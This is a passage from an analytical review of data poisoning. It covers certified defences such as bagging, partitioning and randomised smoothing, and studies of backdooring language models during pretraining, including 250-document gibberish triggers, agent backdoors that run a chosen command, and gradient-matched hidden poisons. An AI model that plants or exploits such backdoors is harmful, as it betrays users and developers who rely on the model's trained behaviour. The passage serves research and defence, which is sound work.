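Jain and colleagues also ran a neural network experiment in which they removed random examples from a set of handwritten digits. The test error changed less with dropout than without it. But an attacker doesn't choose examples at random, so this is weak evidence about poisoning.

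### Does the best learner need to be random?

Learning theorists have compared random learners with deterministic ones, which always produce the same model from the same data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the target and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples with anything, including examples with wrong labels. The learner chooses from a class of rules that sort inputs into two categories. The VC dimension $d$ measures the size of this class as the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

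If some rule in the class is always correct, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to $d\eta$. A deterministic learner achieves this, and a learner with secret random draws can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

Randomness matters when no rule is always correct. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 recorded tosses of a fair coin and has to predict the next one. No learner can have an error rate below 50%, and predicting whichever side came up more often achieves 50%. But the number of heads is usually within about 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter 150 records (1.5%) can almost always make the wrong side the majority. This raises the error rate to nearly 100%.

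Now suppose the learner picks a random threshold between 38% and 62%, and predicts heads if the share of heads is above it. Altering 150 records moves the share by only 1.5 percentage points. This changes the prediction only if the threshold lies between the old share and the new one, which has a chance of about 6%. The error rate rises to about 56%.

An attacker who sees the threshold before altering the records does no better. The coin was fair before the learner picked a threshold, so most thresholds are out of reach. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that any guarantee a learner can achieve with secret random draws can also be achieved, by a suitably designed learner, when the attacker sees the draws. The random threshold therefore doesn't need to be secret to help, because it works by turning a sharp tipping point into a gradual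 change.

Chornomaz and colleagues also show that the best random learner can keep the extra error to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This learner chooses each rule with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises, which is similar to a method from differential privacy.

Neither result gives a useful guarantee for deep networks. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, both $d\eta$ and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ reach 1 at a VC dimension of 100, and a typical deep network's VC dimension is far larger. The learners in both results also use randomness designed to resist poisoning, unlike the random seed in ordinary training.

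### Keeping poisons away from most of the models

Unlike voting across seeds, voting among models trained on different data limits each example's influence.

In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data. If the attacker has altered $m$ of the $n$ training images, a sample of $b$ images drawn with replacement contains no poison with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big)^{b}.$$

If 1% of the images are poisoned, the chance that a sample contains none of them is about 61% for samples of 50 images, but only 0.7% for samples of 500. Certifying a prediction means proving that no permitted attack could change it. The simplest way is to assume that every model whose sample contains a poisoned image votes as the attacker wants. The winning label then needs a large enough lead to survive all those votes changing. The victim therefore has to use tiny samples, which produce weak models,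 or accept a guarantee against far fewer poisoned images.

Samples chosen by a fixed rule can also guarantee protection. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed using such a rule to split the training set into separate parts and training one model on each. Suppose the victim splits the data into 250 parts according to each image's position in the dataset, and fixes every seed. For a certain photo, 150 of the 250 models vote "bird" and 60 vote "dog". Each altered image belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote, which narrows the lead by at most two. The lead is 90, so "bird" still wins after any 44 alterations, even if the attacker knows the split and every seed.

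This guarantee doesn't depend on chance, but it still lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested run-off election, a later version with 250 models, on CIFAR-10. It reached 70% accuracy, and the gradient matching attack succeeded 10% of the time. The attacker altered 500 images. If each model has its own part of the data, that is enough to poison every part, so a guarantee based on counting votes couldn't cover this attack.

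### Noise and denoising

Randomised smoothing keeps all the training images but adds random noise to them. The victim makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a model on each and takes the most common label. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the clean and poisoned datasets are hard to tell apart, so the share of votes for each label can't change much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a label that wins a share $p_A>1/2$ of the votes is safe against any change of total size up to

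$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, over the entire training set.

This allows only a very small poisoning attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the safe size with $\sigma=1$ and 99.9% of the votes is 3.1. Changing every value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16 out of 255 gives a size of 3.5, and doing so to 500 images gives 78.

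Noise this strong also makes the images hard to learn from. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin therefore removed the noise from each image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the attacker's changes didn't affect the diffusion model. To calculate certificates for CIFAR-10, they trained 10,000 models in 1.7 days of graphics-processor time. The models' accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

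They also tested the method without the vote, by training ordinary models on denoised data. These are the results for gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, when the attacker knew the architecture. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 in one version, and had a limit on the overall size of the change to each image in the other:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Success, limit per pixel | Success, limit per image |
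|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 9% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 9% | 11% |

With a limit per pixel, mild noise stopped most attacks and lowered accuracy by 6 points, but similar protection with a limit per image lowered accuracy by 20 points. The success rates in the last row are weak evidence about poisoning, because a model that is wrong 54% of the time gives a target one particular wrong label about 6% of the time even without poisoning.

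The researchers tried to recover some accuracy by first training for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images. This should void the guarantee, because the proof requires the poisons to reach the model only through noisy copies, but the researchers state that the guarantee still holds. Accuracy rose by about 2 points at most.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin point out that attacks fail even at sizes where their method can't certify anything. They suggest that either current attacks are too weak or the certificate is too loose. Their tests can't show which, because they used existing attacks that weren't designed to get around the denoising.

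### Combining sampling with noise

Bagging's guarantee is no stronger when the attacker makes only small pixel changes, and the noise used in smoothing has to mask all the poisoned examples at once. Rose and Oprea combine the two methods by training each model on a random sample of the data, with noise added to the images in that sample. The certificate depends on both how many images the attacker can alter and how much each can change. It can also cover changed labels and, for backdoors, a trigger in the test image.

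The calculation uses $f$-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. One of these, total variation, gives the largest share of the vote that an attack could shift. Suppose each model trains on $b$ images and the attacker can alter a share $q$ of the training set, changing each altered image by a size of at most $r$. If the noise is Gaussian, this share is at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{b}\binom{b}{s}q^{s}(1-q)^{b-s}\Big[2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{r\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big].$$

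The first part of each term is the chance that a sample contains $s$ poisons. The part in square brackets is how far those $s$ poisons can change the noisy sample's distribution. For samples of 100 images, 1% of the data altered and $\sigma=0.5$, the formula gives:

| Largest change per image, $r$ | Largest share of the vote an attack could shift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 62% |
| Unlimited (bagging alone) | 63% |

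Adding noise helps a lot against small changes but hardly at all once $r$, the size of the change, reaches 2. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in experiments on handwritten digits, where the certificate was much stronger than bagging's at $r = 1$ and nearly the same at $r = 2$.

The method did much better than smoothing the whole training set without sampling. On the easy task of telling 1s from 7s, it certified correct predictions for more than 45% of the test images when 2% of the training data was altered by clean-label backdoors that changed each image by a size of at most 1. Smoothing without sampling certified almost nothing once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the data.

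Rose and Oprea again trained many models, 10,000 for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the added noise lowers accuracy. Adding random label changes improved on bagging only for tasks with two classes.

For the attacks that work on CIFAR-10, the combined certificate is hardly better than bagging's. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 8 out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.7. At the noise level that Rose and Oprea used for CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.35$, even one such poison in a sample counts under the formula as 99% as harmful as a poison with no pixel limit.

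## Do the findings hold for language models pretrained from scratch?

The findings largely hold for backdoors. Attackers who don't know the starting weights or the order of the data have poisoned language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the simplest attack, about 250 poisoned documents were enough, however much clean text the training data contained. Dropout is rarely a factor, because large language models generally train without it. But nobody seems to have published a close equivalent of the bird attack, in which innocent-looking text with no trigger makes a newly pretrained model give one chosen wrong answer.

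### What is still random

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Often only the starting weights and the data order are random, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). In that paper, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 across five models trained with both varying, 0.0076 across five with only the starting weights varying, and 0.0072 across five with only the data order varying. As with image classifiers, either source of randomness alone produced nearly the full spread.

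Models with similar losses can behave differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting weights differed.

Text pretraining has no standard counterpart to random crops and flips, and dropout has mostly disappeared from it. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that the usual dropout rate fell from 0.5 in the original work to 0.1 in early language models such as BERT and GPT-2, while none is reported for recent open models such as LLaMA. A model that sees each document only once overfits very little, so dropout has little to prevent. Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia at several dropout rates. The models without dropout performed best, and using it for only the first 35%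 of training still hurt performance.

The same experiments give weak evidence that dropout would resist poisoning. A gradient-based method for changing facts stored in a finished model worked better on BERT models trained without dropout. The researchers suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to overwrite. The evidence is weak because poisons, which also act through gradients, do so during training rather than on a finished model.

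Training in a single pass also makes the attacker's task harder, because a poisoned document can usually affect the weights only once, whereas an altered image in a 40-epoch run can affect them 40 times. The attacker has to compensate with more poisoned documents or more effective ones.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents an attacker needs to poison. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset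 and used three seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Less predictable text has higher perplexity. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack succeeded on every model with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

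Each setting was run with only three seeds, and three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. But the attack succeeded on all 48 models trained on at least 250 poisoned documents, so the failure rate across these settings is probably below about 6%. The strength of the backdoor varied between seeds. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges for different model sizes overlapped throughout training, so model size made little difference beyond the variation between seeds. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order.

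### Dilution and chance

Poisoning succeeded with 250 documents in both the smallest model and the largest. If success depended on the poisoned *share* of the data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400. A developer therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean text to prevent this kind of poisoning. A larger dataset may even help the attacker, since it draws on more places where someone could plant a document.

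Randomly discarding data doesn't help much either. Suppose a developer throws away half of all documents at random, and an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to remain. If the attacker plants 600, about 300 will remain, with a standard deviation of 12. The chance that fewer than 250 remain is about 1 in 50,000. The attacker has to plant roughly twice as many documents, but the outcome is almost as certain as it would be without the discarding.

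The same reasoning applies to documents lost by chance when a developer collects and cleans web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines what happens during these stages to text that an attacker plants on other people's web pages, and notes that even a small amount could be enough if it survives. The reasoning would not apply to a filter that recognises poisons, because it would remove them more often than clean documents.

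Clean text probably dilutes the backdoor so little because it rarely contains the trigger, and so rarely teaches the model what should follow it. The spam filter's new word worked the same way. A targeted attack on an ordinary bird photo is different, because clean bird photos push the classifier towards the right answer. We therefore can't assume that the number of poisons a targeted attack needs also stays constant as the dataset grows. Most of the image experiments varied the number of poisons but kept the dataset the same size, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their share of the data.

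The required number isn't perfectly constant. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already trained chat model, on datasets of different sizes. They fitted the success rate with

$$\text{success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisons. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisons for an 80% success rate with 1,000 examples and about 34 with 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

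Dilution can still defeat an attacker who has barely enough poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even when the researchers added 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data lowered the rate once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. But some dilution helped the attack. When the size of the training set was fixed, the rate rose and then fell as the poisoned share increased.

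The share also matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with a share $\epsilon$ of corrupted tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Halving the corrupted share divides the damage by $2^a$, so adding clean data does protect against this kind of attack.

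### Does the order of the poisons matter?

The shuffle determines when a model is trained on each poisoned example. To test whether this timing matters, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from saved checkpoints. They added a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

One test varied how often a batch contained poisoned examples and how many it contained. The attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Packing many into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, shuffling helps the attacker by spreading the poisoned examples out.

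In another test, they started poisoning after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps. With the same learning rate at each point, four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate, regardless of how much clean text the model had seen. They repeated this with three seeds. When they used the model's original learning rates, the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint.

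Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakens the backdoor. In the Pythia model, the attack's success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones reduced the success rate almost to zero.

A random shuffle might therefore protect a model if it put every poisoned document early in training, but this almost never happens. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the last tenth of training contains 25 of them on average, and the chance that it contains fewer than 10 is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who wants training to end on clean data has to arrange that deliberately.

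Later training weakens a backdoor most when it contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants might choose less effective examples.

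### Seeds matter more for harder attacks

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found much larger differences between seeds. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to run a chosen command whenever a trigger appeared.

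The pretraining recipe used a single pass over the data and lists no dropout. It included gradient clipping, but this normally limits the gradient of a whole batch, not of each example, so it doesn't provide the guarantee of differential privacy.

The researchers trained three seeds for each setting. These are the results for their more effective type of poison, with a trigger made of ordinary text:

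| Model size | Average success | Lowest seed | Highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% | 83.5% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

(A prompt counts as a success if the agent produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts.)

As with MetaPoison, the seed mattered most when the attack's success was uncertain. Whether the attack worked on the middle-sized model depended on the seed, but the largest model was vulnerable under all three.

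With a rarer trigger, the attack succeeded on an average of only 10.5% of prompts at the largest model size, ranging from 3.8% to 20.0% across three seeds. In single runs with the same trigger at lower poisoning rates, it succeeded on 0.8% of prompts when 0.01% of the data was poisoned and on 1.4% when only 0.0005% was poisoned. Poisoning less data is unlikely to have made the attack stronger, so this difference probably reflects chance.

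The lowest rate still meant 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that the gibberish backdoor needed, so 250 is not a general threshold. Hu and colleagues wanted a more specific behaviour that also had to survive several stages of clean training.

### Poisons in the open and hidden poisons

In both of these studies, the poisoned documents openly contained the behaviour the attacker wanted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also used poisoned documents of this kind in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In most of their tests, they poisoned 0.1% of the data with imitation chats in which an assistant does what the attacker wants. They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless.

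Three of the attacks used a trigger, and two of them still worked after the clean training. One made the model produce gibberish, and its effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The other made the model repeat private instructions. The third attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on safety after the clean training.

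The fourth attack needed no trigger and taught models false or biased comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The models shifted towards the attacker's preferred answers on questions worded differently from those in the poisons. Of these attacks, this one has the goal closest to the bird attack's, because it causes errors on ordinary inputs. But its poisons contain the error explicitly, so they are more like a copy of the bird photo labelled "dog".

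In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret answer, neither of which appears in the data, then uses gradient matching to write poisons that teach the model to give that answer to that prompt. Text can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the method adjusts the probability of each possible token and then samples the poisons from those probabilities.

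The researchers made the poisons with one trained model and tested them on another that started from different random weights. When poisons made up 0.003% of the data, a 360-million-parameter model recognised the secrets so well that the probability of an unpoisoned model doing the same by chance was as low as $10^{-14}$.

This is strong evidence that the poisons survived a new seed, but it doesn't mean that the model reliably gave the secret answers. The test only asks whether the right token is among the model's most likely predictions. If the cutoff is the top 20 of 49,136 tokens, the probability of getting four one-token answers right by luck is

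$$\Big(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\Big)^4\approx 3\times10^{-14}.$$

A model could therefore reach this result without ranking any of the four answers first, which would count as a failure in the image experiments.

The method is closer to the clean-label image attacks than the others are, but its poisons are jumbled strings of words that would not pass as ordinary text. A standard quality filter marked all of them as low quality. The attack also needs a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, which serves as a kind of trigger.

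The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | Behaviour appears openly in the data? | Trigger needed? | Independent pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | In three of four attacks | 35 poisoned models, with no repeated seeds reported |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | No | Yes, a secret prompt | Total not stated, with no repeated seeds reported |
| Souly and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 72, with three seeds per setting |
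| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Three seeds per setting at 0.1% poisoned, one at lower rates |

Zhang and colleagues' runs cover seven poisoning settings and five model sizes. Similar results across sizes make a lucky seed a less likely explanation, but they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the same run. Bouaziz and colleagues tested four secrets in each experiment, which gives some idea of how much results vary between secrets, but not between seeds.

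### What has to be inferred from image classifiers

None of the four studies tested dropout during pretraining. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) uses dropout, at a rate of 0.1, in a defence against backdoors in language models, but it applies the defence while fine-tuning models that already contain a backdoor. The defence also combines dropout with another form of regularisation.

The image and speech results suggest that mild dropout wouldn't reliably stop an attack on a language model, but the argument that dropout noise averages out is weaker here. Using the numbers from the earlier example, if a model trains once on each of 250 poisoned documents and only those steps count, the total pull is 1.6 times the noise, compared with ten times after 10,000 steps. Dropout could plausibly hinder a weak attack more here than it does for images, though the developer would still have to accept a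 worse model.

It is also only an inference that a targeted attack without a trigger could work through innocent-looking text. Gradient matching does this with images, and Bouaziz and colleagues showed that it can teach a language model something that never appears in the data. But their secret prompt was random text, so the clean data did little to train the model toward another answer. For an ordinary question, the clean data may contain the right answer many times. The attacker would also have to write poisons that read naturally, which allows much less freedom than slightly changing pixels.

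Voting between models with different seeds would be even less attractive than for image classifiers, because each extra vote requires another pretraining run. The compute this takes already limits research on seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of clean pretraining, ran most of its settings only once. It repeated its most important 3-billion-parameter comparison with just two more seeds, each with new starting weights and a new data order.
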